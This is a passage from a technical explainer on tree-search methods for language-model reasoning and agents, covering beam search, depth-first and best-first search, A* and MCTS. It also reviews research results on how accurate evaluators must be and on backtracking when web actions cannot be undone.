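| 10, 13, 36 | 36 − 13 = 23 | 10, 23 | 1 |
| 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | 6 |
| 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | 0 |

The beam now holds (4, 6) and (10, 23). The third step, 4 × 6, gives 24.

Depth-first search with a threshold of 1 starts from the same five proposals. It discards 9 + 10 = 19, which scores 1, and goes first to (10, 13, 36). Both successors of that state score 1 or less, so it returns to the start and takes the next-best state, (6, 9, 13). From there it goes to (4, 6) and then to 24. It never extends (10, 13, 13) or (4, 4, 10), but both remain available for backtracking.

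The two methods differ more if the evaluator makes one more mistake. Suppose it gives (10, 13, 13) a score of 4 and (6, 9, 13) a score of 3. The beam now contains two dead ends, and the search has discarded every state that could lead to 24, so more computation on the third step can't help. Depth-first search tries the two dead ends first, then returns to the start and tries (6, 9, 13). A beam of width 3 would also solve the puzzle, but the designer has to choose the width before the search begins.

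Choosing that width takes trial and error. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) settled on a width of 3 for its beam search because wider beams used too much of the budget and narrower ones behaved almost greedily. If the program has pruned every candidate in the beam search of *LogicTrack* (2026), it brings back the best one so that the search can continue.

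### Best-first search and A*

Best-first search keeps every state it has found but not yet extended, and always extends the one with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree.

```
waiting = [start]
while waiting is not empty and budget remains:
    state = remove the highest-scoring state from waiting
    if state passes the goal test: return state
    score all proposed successors of state and add them to waiting
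```

Best-first search can leave a branch sooner than depth-first search. In the booking example, when options are scored by money left, flight A with the hotel scored 110 and flight B, still unexplored, scored 190, so best-first search would switch to B without trying the taxi.

But the same example shows how best-first search can go wrong. Flight B with the hotel leaves €50, while two worse branches, flight A with the hotel and flight C alone, each leave €110. The search would extend both before returning to B. Money left falls with every purchase, so this score favours plans with little booked so far.

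A* is a version of best-first search that corrects for this. It extends the state with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose the agent knows that the hotel costs €140 and that no transfer costs less than €10. When only the flight has been chosen, h is €150, so f is €300 for A, €360 for B and €440 for C. The search follows A until the taxi raises its total to €410, then switches to B and completes that booking at €360 without extending C. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* always finds the cheapest solution that can be built from the available steps.

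LLM searches rarely have an h that is guaranteed never to overestimate the remaining distance to the goal. In the systems that Sharon surveyed, every score came from a language model or another learned function, rather than from a calculation on an explicit model of the task. These scores usually estimate the chance of success, not the distance to the goal. ToolChain* and Q*, two methods that run A* with a language model, also estimate h from data or from the model's guesses, so they lose A*'s guarantee of finding an optimal solution. In Game of 24, g wouldn't help either, because every solution takes three steps.

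*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts* uses the probability that the language model assigns to its own steps instead of a separate rating. It extends the state with the lowest ratio of depth to path probability, a rule known as Levin tree search. A two-step path with probability 0.5 gets 2 / 0.5 = 4, and a one-step path with probability 0.2 gets 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the search extends the two-step path. This works only to the extent that likely steps are also good steps.

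### Monte Carlo tree search

In the methods above, a state normally keeps the score it gets when the search first finds it. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps revising its estimates, using results from further down the tree. It was developed for the board game Go and later became a core part of AlphaGo. Each round has four phases.

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    select:    from the start, follow the best branches to a state
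               that still has room for new successors
    expand:    add one or more proposed successors
    simulate:  continue from a new state to an end and record the reward
    back up:   add the reward to the average of every state on the path
return the best solution found
```

The selection phase usually applies a formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, write it as follows. From state s, take the action a with the highest value of

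Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

- Q(s, a) is the average reward so far after taking action a in state s. It favours branches that have done well.
- N(s) is the number of times the search has visited state s, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken action a from there. A small number makes the second term large, so the formula favours branches the search has rarely tried.
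- c is a constant that the designer sets. A larger c means more exploration.

Suppose the puzzle search has gone through the start 10 times, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| State after first step | Visits | Average reward | UCT with c = 1 | UCT with c = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 13, 36 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| 6, 9, 13 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| 4, 4, 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.72 | 0.50 |

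With c = 0.2, the search goes back to (10, 13, 36), the dead end that looks best so far. With c = 1, it tries (4, 4, 10). If it then adds the successor (4, 6) and the simulation ends with 4 × 6 = 24, the reward is 1 and the average for (4, 4, 10) rises from 0.2 to 0.6. In this puzzle the search can stop there, because arithmetic confirms the answer. On a task with only a noisy evaluator, it would continue, and the averages would become more reliable. Even a small c doesn't permanently exclude a branch, because ln N(s) keeps growing while the branch's visit count stays the same.

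The formula would divide by zero for actions with no visits, so it needs a separate rule for them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the standard rule, which is to try those actions first. This is simple in a board game with a fixed list of moves, but a language model can always generate another step, so the program needs a limit of k actions per state.

A language model can also change how simulations work. In *LogicTrack*, the model writes up to k complete continuations from the selected state. The program adds the first step of each to the tree, then checks the remaining steps one by one as the rollout, which requires no further calls to the model. Other systems skip the rollout and have an evaluator score the new state.

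The back-up rule can vary too. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* recommends keeping the highest reward found below a state when a reliable test confirms success, as in programming, and the average reward when scores are noisy. If one of ten continuations passes every test, that one is enough, so the nine failures shouldn't lower the branch's value.

### Going back without staying shallow

MCTS can return to any state in its tree, but doing so uses budget that could go toward searching deeper. With five successors per state and a budget of 100 new states, a search that expanded the tree evenly would fill the first two levels and just over half of the third. On a 20-step task, MCTS would then select the other 17 steps through single-pass rollouts.

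*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on mathematics, coding and logic problems. Each row gives average accuracy over four benchmarks, the same four for both Qwen models and a different set for Llama.

| Model | Single answer | Beam search | MCTS | Width-limited tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6% | 56.9% | 56.1% | 62.4% |
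| Qwen3-8B | 24.9% | 34.4% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 40.7% | 41.2% | 45.7% |

Beam search and MCTS scored within a point of each other for every model, although only MCTS can backtrack and it generated at least twice as many tokens. On these tasks, the ability to backtrack made little difference by itself.

The last column is the researchers' own method. It limits the number of states at each depth, as a beam does, but adds them one at a time. Once a level is full, the search can extend only states on that level or below it, which makes it go deeper but restricts backtracking. It chooses among those states with a UCT-style formula and can leave a branch that is going badly for another one. An optional rule frees some places by deleting the relatives of each finished solution. That rule, and another that stops the search when enough answers agree, may account for part of the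 improvement.

### What *Tree of Thoughts* found

Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-4 in May 2023. For Game of 24, they used 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 by how long people take to solve them. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the model writes intermediate steps and then its answer in a single pass.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
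| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, revised up to 10 times after being told it was wrong | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| *Tree of Thoughts*, b = 1 | 45% |
| *Tree of Thoughts*, b = 5 | 74% |

The "best of 100" rows count a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts is correct. Game of 24 has an exact checker, so a real system could pick out a correct one.

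With b = 1, the search keeps only one state and so can't backtrack, yet it scored 41 points higher than chain of thought. That gain came from proposing several steps and scoring them before choosing one. Keeping five states instead of one added another 29 points, also without backtracking.

In an error analysis, about 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, because the step was invalid or 24 could no longer be reached. Checking each step helped so much because everything the model wrote after such a failure was wasted.

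The researchers also tested which of GPT-4's two roles mattered more by replacing it with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time.

| Proposes steps | Scores states | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

A weaker evaluator cost 10 points, and a weaker proposer cost 43. In this puzzle, finding good steps was harder than recognising them.

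The gains were much smaller on tasks where GPT-4 already did well. A simple version of the search raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on grade-school mathematics problems and from 82% to 83% on a set of general-knowledge questions. In the writing task, GPT-4 rated the coherence of each passage out of 10. Search scored 7.56 and chain of thought 6.93, but repeatedly revising one directly written draft, without tree search, scored 7.67.

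A separate experiment tested backtracking on 20 five-by-five crosswords, using depth-first search. At each step, GPT-4 proposed words for the remaining clues, and the program filled in the most promising one without changing any letters already on the board. If GPT-4 judged that any remaining clue had become impossible, the program pruned that state and backtracked. It stopped after 100 steps and returned the deepest state it had explored.

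| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Crosswords solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Depth-first search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Depth-first search, best state it visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

Removing backtracking reduced the share of correct words from 60% to 20%. The version without backtracking could also overwrite earlier words and had at most 20 steps instead of 100, so part of the difference may come from the smaller budget.

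Pruning raised the overall scores but also removed some correct solutions. Without pruning, the search found the full solutions to four crosswords but returned only one of them as its answer. The pruned search couldn't solve three of those four within 100 steps. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct but rare words, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". With only 20 crosswords, each one counts for five percentage points, so the word scores are more informative than the number of crosswords solved.

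### Later models on the same puzzles

Results for the same search vary widely between papers. With GPT-4o, *MDToC* (2025) reports 88% on Game of 24 using *Tree of Thoughts* and 9% using chain of thought. In *HCoT*, a beam search of width 5 with GPT-4o solved only 55.7% of all 1,362 puzzles, including the easy ones. This fell to 45.4% when the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, was raised from 0.7 to 1.0. A single prompt asking GPT-4o to imagine three experts working through the puzzle together solved 3.2%, less than the 5.7% for direct answers. Such prompts are sometimes also called "Tree of Thoughts", but no program stores or compares states.

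Beam search can do worse with a newer model. In *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search*, Cheng (2026) ran the beam search on the original 100 puzzles and solved 66% with GPT-4o-mini but only 43% with the later Qwen3-27B. Cheng found that the beam often filled with nearly identical states. In Game of 24, for example, 10 − 4 followed by 13 − 9 leaves the same numbers as 13 − 9 followed by 10 − 4. Cheng's method lowers a state's score for each similar state the search has already selected. This raised Qwen3-27B to 65% and GPT-4o-mini to 72%, but GPT-4 fell from 67% to 61%, probably because the penalty also pushed the search away from good states.

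A search can remove a lot of duplication by skipping states that contain nothing new. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) reports that this could prune 88.2% of Game of 24 states on average.

Reasoning models do much better in a single pass. Around the start of 2025, Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, tested five models on 25 Game of 24 puzzles and three equally large sets of other arithmetic problems. OpenAI's o1 averaged 90% over the four sets, so it must have solved at least 60% of the puzzles, even if it scored 100% on the other sets. The puzzles were still the hardest set for the models as a group. In June 2025 the researchers tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and concluded that these newer models still had trouble searching efficiently. They told the models not to write code and switched off ChatGPT's coding tools,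 because a short program can try every expression. An agent that can run code therefore doesn't need LLM-guided tree search for this puzzle.

*Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) reached 98.9% on Countdown, a similar puzzle with four numbers and a varying target, using a model trained specifically for that puzzle.

Crossword results have changed even more. *Darmok* (2026), a system built on Claude and Gemini models, answered 461 of 463 clues in 16 cryptic crosswords and completed 14 of the grids without an error. Cryptic clues use wordplay and are generally harder than the clues in small crosswords. In one set of runs, the system settled about three quarters of the clues on its first pass and nearly all the rest in up to three more passes, which used letters from crossing answers. This let it use the constraints between words without exploring a large tree of partly filled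 grids.

Other puzzles remain difficult. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) reports scores of 74.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 66.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a sample of 255 human-written puzzles covering ciphers, riddles and wordplay.

### Matching the algorithm to the tree

In a survey of published systems, Sharon found that systems for tasks with short solutions, such as Game of 24, tend to keep several states and compare them at each step, while those for tasks with longer solutions, such as crosswords and programming, tend to follow one path to an end before comparing it with others. Sharon doesn't claim that solution length causes this difference, and the survey didn't test whether these algorithms work best for their tasks.

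According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, methods that rely on the model's own ratings suit tasks where those ratings are reliable or time is short, while MCTS works better when early states are misleading or rewards come only at the end.

| Method | What it remembers | Can it go back? | Tree it suits | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth-first search | Every state found | Yes, it drops nothing | Very shallow, with few candidates per state | Runs out of budget before reaching a solution |
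| Beam search, including *Tree of Thoughts* "BFS" | The best b states at the current level | No | Short solutions with informative early scores | Drops the only good state, or fills with near-duplicates |
| Depth-first search | The current path and its untried alternatives | Yes, except to pruned states | Deep, with dead ends that show early | Spends the budget below one bad choice, or prunes a correct state |
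| Best-first search | Every state waiting for extension, with its score | Yes, to any waiting state | Uneven, with scores that are comparable across depths | Follows misleading scores, or keeps returning to shallow states |
| Monte Carlo tree search | The tree, with visit counts and average rewards | Yes, to any state with room for new successors | Longer solutions with noisy or late rewards | Stays shallow and leaves most of the task to rollouts |

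## How accurate the scoring of partial plans must be

In the Game of 24 example, one extra scoring mistake left beam search with only dead ends. Re-ranking is less exposed to such mistakes because it uses its evaluator only once, on finished attempts, while a search uses one at every level.

Suppose only one path leads to the goal, and the search keeps it only if an evaluator approves it at each of five levels. If the evaluator is right 90% of the time, the path survives with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% accuracy, it survives 33% of the time. With re-ranking, the evaluator judges each finished attempt only once, so it would keep a good one 90% or 80% of the time, respectively.

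Like the compounding formula for an agent's steps, this calculation assumes independent, equally reliable judgements and no recovery from mistakes. It also leaves out the main reason to search, which is that a search may find a good plan when every independent attempt would fail and re-ranking would have no good attempt to pick.

Most searches rank candidates against each other instead of passing or failing each one. Suppose each level has four candidates, only one of them good, and the evaluator's accuracy is the chance that it ranks the good one above any given bad one. The table shows how often each method chooses the good plan, assuming re-ranking also picks from four attempts, only one of them good.

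| Accuracy on each pair | Re-ranking | Search keeping one state per level | Search keeping two states per level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 73% | 21% | 65% |
| 80% | 51% | 4% | 33% |

Keeping a second state makes up most of the difference at 90% accuracy, because the good state stays in the beam even if one other state scores higher. But the table overstates the benefit of the wider beam because it treats every comparison as independent. An evaluator that scores a good state too low will probably rank several others above it.

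Backtracking also helps because the search keeps the good state, so a wrong score wastes time instead of losing the solution. If every wrong turn were detected and the search got one fresh try at each level, the 59% would rise to 95% (0.99⁵). But if the evaluator keeps giving a bad branch high scores, nothing triggers backtracking.

### An experiment with a corrupted oracle

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how much accuracy a search needs by controlling the accuracy directly. They used two kinds of task. In text-to-SQL, the agent turns a question into a database query, and the researchers took 400 questions from a dataset called Spider and 300 from a harder one called Bird. The other task was 500 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, which the agent solved by writing short Python programs. The same model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote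 all the programs under three planning methods:

- *Re-ranking* chooses among complete programs.
- *Iterative correction* revises a complete program for up to ten rounds. It stops early if the score passes 0.99 or fails to improve for three rounds.
- *Tree search* builds the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It extends the partial program with the highest score, asks the model to complete each new candidate, and gives the candidate the score of its best completion. It stops when it has a complete program.

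The evaluator was an oracle that compared each program's output with the correct output. The researchers then made it less accurate by changing its score from s to 1 − s at a set rate.

When the oracle was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction on all three datasets. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it began to beat both. Iterative correction mostly did no better than re-ranking until the oracle was perfect. With a perfect oracle, the methods solved the following percentages of tasks:

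| Dataset | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

Tree search beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin only on Spider. On Bird, tree search missed 25 questions that iterative correction answered, and in 12 of those it had picked the wrong partial program from several with the same score. Early in a search, before any completion is correct, even a perfect oracle may score every step zero. On GSM8K, tree search was so slow that the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems.

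The 90% figure depends on this design. An inverted verdict is an extreme error because it changes a wrong maths answer's score from 0 to 1. Tree search takes the best score among a step's completions, so one inverted verdict can rank a bad step first. At 90% accuracy, the chance of at least one inverted verdict is 41% among five wrong programs and 65% among ten. A real evaluator's errors are usually less extreme, but the same error may recur on every similar program.

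The oracle also scored only finished programs, because the search completed every candidate before scoring it. When Chen and colleagues tried to save time by having LLMs score partial programs, the LLMs struggled. Scoring partial plans is therefore harder than the task the 90% figure comes from.

### What execution feedback added

Chen and colleagues next replaced the oracle with LLM evaluators. They showed each evaluator pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, and counted how often the correct one scored higher, so guessing would give 50%.

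| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B with execution feedback | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with execution feedback | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

The researchers read 50 of CodeLlama's mistakes on Bird and found that in half of them it had preferred a query that didn't run. They therefore ran every program, scored any that failed as zero, and showed the evaluator the output of the rest. On text-to-SQL, this feedback helped more than using a stronger model, since GPT-3.5 Turbo with it scored about 13 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo without it.

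Even so, tree search gained little over re-ranking. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and execution feedback, re-ranking solved 67.0% of Spider questions and tree search solved 66.0%. On Bird, re-ranking solved 22.3% and tree search 22.7%. The researchers also examined 28 Spider questions that, with a fine-tuned CodeLlama evaluator and feedback, re-ranking answered correctly and tree search did not. In 17, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 11, the search stopped before finding a correct program, which a better evaluator alone might not fix.

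In the oracle experiments, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. With LLM evaluators on Bird, it took 263 to 405 seconds per question, compared with 16 to 24 for re-ranking. Iterative correction took 41 to 85 seconds, so tree search was only 3 to 10 times slower than that method. Execution feedback shortened the slowest tree search by about a third, because the search could discard broken programs sooner.

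### Whether newer evaluators reach 90%

The evaluators in that experiment date from 2023. More recent benchmarks test how well stronger models judge agents' partial work, which is closer to the scoring that tree search requires.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories from agents that answered research questions, called software tools and handled customer requests. People labelled all 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, and 20 models then labelled the same steps. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first harmful step, or the absence of one, in 65.8% of trajectories. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 71.0% and 57.5% on the same two measures.

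People don't reach 90% on these labels either. Two annotators working independently agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they had seen labels suggested by AI models. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without those suggestions, its labels matched the originals 84% of the time. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore probably matters of opinion. The scores also aren't directly comparable with the 90% from the oracle experiment, because there are three possible labels here instead of two.

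The test is easier than a search in one respect, because the models saw the whole trajectory, including what happened after each step, while an evaluator in a search has to judge a state before its consequences appear. The models also called too many steps helpful. If an evaluator overrates every candidate equally, their ranking stays the same, but a depth-first search that backtracks only when a score falls below a threshold can fail to backtrack when it should.

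*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests evaluators without the benefit of hindsight. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history up to one decision, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, and the evaluator has to choose between the two actions. The middle columns are the four tool-use benchmarks that supplied the tasks.

| Evaluator | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
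| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-4B trained as an evaluator | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

Accuracy varies widely around these averages. Claude 4.5 Haiku scores above 90% on two sets of tasks but does worse than chance on another, even though it and GPT-5 helped check the labels, which should have favoured them if anything. A much smaller model did far better on BFCL after training on examples from that benchmark, and it also did well on GTA, which its training data didn't include.

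One of the BFCL cases suggests why general models did badly there. A user asks the agent to copy some files into a folder. The copy tool accepts only files in the current directory, so the agent has to change directory first. An evaluator that hasn't learned this rule will give a higher score to the wrong action, copying the files directly, because it looks sensible. An agent that tried the command could learn from the tool's response.

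Li and colleagues had various models pick the best of eight attempts on GTA and BFCL. Models that had scored below 50% in the pairwise test often lowered the agent's success rate.

Neither benchmark covers the stronger models released later in 2026, so these scores probably understate what an evaluator can do now. Accuracy will likely still vary between tasks after the averages change. Tree search needs a less accurate evaluator to beat a single pass than the 90% accuracy at which it overtook re-ranking. In Game of 24, for example, search still did far better than a single chain of thought when Yao and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 as the evaluator.

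### Scores get worse further from the end

Scoring accuracy averaged over all steps can also hide a difference between early and late steps. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured this on 23 sets of maths problems, using a 7B model and a process reward model (PRM) trained to score its reasoning steps. The correlation between the score and whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were also less reliable on types of problem that the PRM hadn't seen in training.

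The more a search method depended on early scores, the worse it did. Best-first search, which compares unfinished states from all over the tree, solved 46.0% of problems. Beam search solved about 72%. Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions, solved 71.2% and had the best average rank among the search methods. None of them significantly beat re-ranking eight attempts, which solved 72.7%.

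This pattern is a problem for search because the first decision often matters most, as in the knowledge-graph experiments, and the evaluator has the least information when scoring it.

### Why more search can make results worse

A larger search considers more states, so it is more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find a bad one that the evaluator overrates. *Over-optimisation* occurs when a search gets better at finding high scores without getting better at the task.

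Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of being good, and each bad candidate has a 2% chance of scoring higher than every good one. The search picks the candidate with the highest score.

| Candidates | At least one is good | No bad one is overrated | The search picks a good one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 83% | 34% |
| 30 | 79% | 56% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 15% | 15% |

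Going from 10 candidates to 30 improves accuracy because good candidates are still scarce. With 100, the search almost always has a good candidate but rarely picks it, so accuracy falls. This decline assumes that an overrated bad candidate beats every good one. In practice, good candidates sometimes score high by chance too, so accuracy may level off instead.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, give a more general version. They model each score as the true value plus a bias and random noise. Pick any cutoff. If every good state scores below it and at least one bad state scores above it, a search that keeps only the top state must choose a bad one. The probability of this is at least

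q × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]

- q is the probability that all the good states score below the cutoff. It shrinks as the number of good states grows.
- r is a lower bound on the probability that any given bad state scores above the cutoff. It grows with the noise and shrinks as the true gap between good and bad states widens.
- N is the number of bad states.

A model that proposes few good steps makes both parts worse, because fewer good states can score highly and more bad ones can do so by chance. With a beam of width w, at least w bad states have to pass the cutoff instead of one, so a wider beam reduces the risk without removing it. The risks at successive levels compound, as in the 0.9⁵ calculation.

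Yu, Li and Wang (2025) looked for this effect in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* by running beam search on maths problems with two 7B models and trained evaluators. They completed each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and problem set, the search had at some point held partial solutions that could have succeeded but dropped all of them.

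The researchers also increased the number of candidates at the first step to as many as 256. More problems then had at least one good candidate, but the evaluator picked a good one only slightly more often, and sometimes less often. The problem was worst when good candidates were rare, which is when search can help most. As the searches got bigger, their early advantage over repeated sampling disappeared.

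Yu and colleagues found that searches kept a good state up to 12 percentage points more often when they chose states at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones. On the harder problem sets, even a nearly uniform random choice did better than taking the highest scores. Completing each candidate once and having the same evaluator score the finished solution instead of the partial one also helped, with gains of 2 to 6 points.

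Errors that several states share need a different remedy. An evaluator that overrates one state will probably overrate its near-copies too, and these can fill a beam. Joo and Klabjan therefore subtract a penalty when the selected states resemble each other, much as Cheng's method does in Game of 24. With 64 parallel solutions on the MATH-500 problem set, this raised beam search's accuracy from 66.4% to 70.2% with one model and from 76.6% to 78.8% with another. The average improvements they report, 17% to 35%, are relative and come mostly from competition problems where beam search solved so few that one or two more made a large difference.

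### A search that settles too early

The evaluator isn't always the only cause of a decline. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) tested Monte Carlo tree search with increasing budgets on GSM8K and Game of 24. The standard version followed AlphaZero, using Llama 2 7B to propose steps and a network trained on that model's solutions to score them. The paper's alternative, *ReSCALE*, uses the same model and evaluator but a different rule for choosing what to explore.

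| Task | Budget (tokens) | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Small (500–2,000) | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | Medium (6,000–8,000) | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | Large (16,000–18,000) | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24 | Small (200–2,000) | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24 | Medium (2,000–4,000) | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24 | Large (4,000–6,000) | 82.9% | 85.3% |

In the examined trees that had led to wrong answers, the standard search kept returning to a few actions and barely explored the rest. It also tends to choose the action it has visited most, so an action that looks good early can receive most of the budget and then be chosen because of it. A larger budget made the imbalance worse.

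ReSCALE changes how the search divides its budget among the possible first actions. It starts with *Gumbel sampling*, which adds random noise to the log-probability that the model assigns to each action and keeps the highest totals. Likely actions usually get through, but others have a chance. *Sequential Halving* then works like a knockout tournament. With eight actions and a budget of 24 simulations, for example, there are three rounds of eight simulations each:

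1. Each of the eight actions gets one simulation, and the worse half drop out.
2. Each of the remaining four gets two simulations, and again half drop out.
3. The last two get four simulations each, and the search takes the better one.

No action can use up the budget before the others have been tested enough. In a separate test on GSM8K, the full method scored 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

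The figures in the table are averages over several settings for each budget. The new rule made large searches more dependable, but the best single setting on Game of 24 was a small AlphaZero-style search, at 86.7%. Llama 2 7B is also a model from 2023, and a stronger model might propose fewer bad actions. Sequential Halving will still choose a bad action if the evaluator consistently overrates it.

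### Testing an evaluator before building a search

A designer can find most of these problems without writing the search. Testing for them requires a set of tasks with known outcomes, the agent that will propose the actions, and the evaluator.

1. Add every exact check the task allows, such as whether a program runs or whether a booking is within budget. These checks are cheap, and the learned evaluator then has to judge only the candidates that pass.

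2. Collect partial trajectories. Run the agent on the tasks, stop at various depths and have it propose k actions from each state. Some of these states should follow the agent's own mistakes, because a real search will reach such states. Li and colleagues combined steps proposed from correct histories with steps from complete runs that had failed.

3. Label each resulting state as good or bad according to whether the agent can still reach the goal from it. Yu and colleagues did this by continuing from each state 4 times on easy problems and 16 times on hard ones. The number matters. If only one continuation in ten succeeds, 4 tries will miss a good state 66% of the time and 16 tries will miss it 19% of the time. Where the agent can't repeat its actions safely, people can label the states. They should judge whether the goal is still within reach, since an agent can often repair a wrong step.

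4. Measure pairwise accuracy at each depth. Take pairs of candidates from the same state, one good and one bad, and count how often the good one scores higher. Show the evaluator only what it would see during the search. With 100 independent pairs at a given depth, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so smaller samples can't reliably distinguish 80% from 90%. For best-first search, also compare states from different depths.

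5. Count the good branches that the search would wrongly drop. Apply the planned beam width or score threshold to the labelled candidates. Among the cases with at least one good state, record how often none survives. Then repeat the count with two and four times as many candidates, to see whether a larger search would drop good states more often.

Suppose the planned search keeps a good state in 80% of cases at the first level, 90% at the second and 95% at the third. If these rates are independent, the search keeps a good path through all three levels 68% of the time. The first level loses good states most often, so the designer might use a wider beam there. If that raised the first rate to 92%, the search would keep a good path 79% of the time.

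The same evaluator should also re-rank complete attempts at the same tasks. If it picks a correct attempt 85% of the time when there is one, a search with 79% survival starts at a disadvantage. The search can make up for this only by finding good plans on tasks where all the independent attempts fail. If the scores are inaccurate early in a plan but accurate at the end, the search can complete each candidate before scoring it, though this takes more compute. If the scores correlate weakly with final success at every depth, Wei and colleagues recommend re-ranking or a vote among a few attempts instead of tree search. A vote is the better choice in this case because re-ranking depends on the same scores.

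## Going back in a live environment

Even a perfect evaluator is of little use if the agent can't return to the state that scored best. On a website, the agent may have filled in forms, put items in a basket or charged a card, and restoring the earlier text in the prompt doesn't undo those actions.

Suppose the booking agent puts flight A in the airline's basket, discovers that the last bus leaves too early, and presses the browser's back button. The list of flights looks the same as before, but flight A is still in the basket because the airline's server stores it. If the agent adds flight B and checks out, it pays €360 for two flights and can't afford the hotel.

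*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides a website's state into temporary state, such as scroll position, open tabs and half-filled forms, and persistent state, such as the site's database and the browser's cookies. The back button may erase text the agent typed, and it doesn't undo the agent's changes on the server.

### Snapshots, replay, undo and simulation

An agent can return to an earlier state in three ways, or it can avoid the need to return by simulating its actions first.

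| Method | What it requires | Sign that it has failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore a snapshot | A saved copy of everything the agent's actions can change | The restored copy disagrees with something outside it, such as a card statement |
| Reset and replay | A fixed starting point, and actions that have the same effect every time | A replayed action causes an error or leads to a different page |
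| Undo | A way to reverse every action since the earlier state | The page looks right, but typed text is missing or the basket has an extra item |
| Simulate instead of acting | Predictions accurate enough to separate good actions from bad ones | The real page differs from the predicted one, or every candidate gets a similar score |

Snapshots are the most dependable method when the agent's operator controls the whole environment. They suit software tasks, as in Li and colleagues' TreeFlex. Researchers can also snapshot a private copy of a website, including its database, but no one outside an airline can snapshot its real site.

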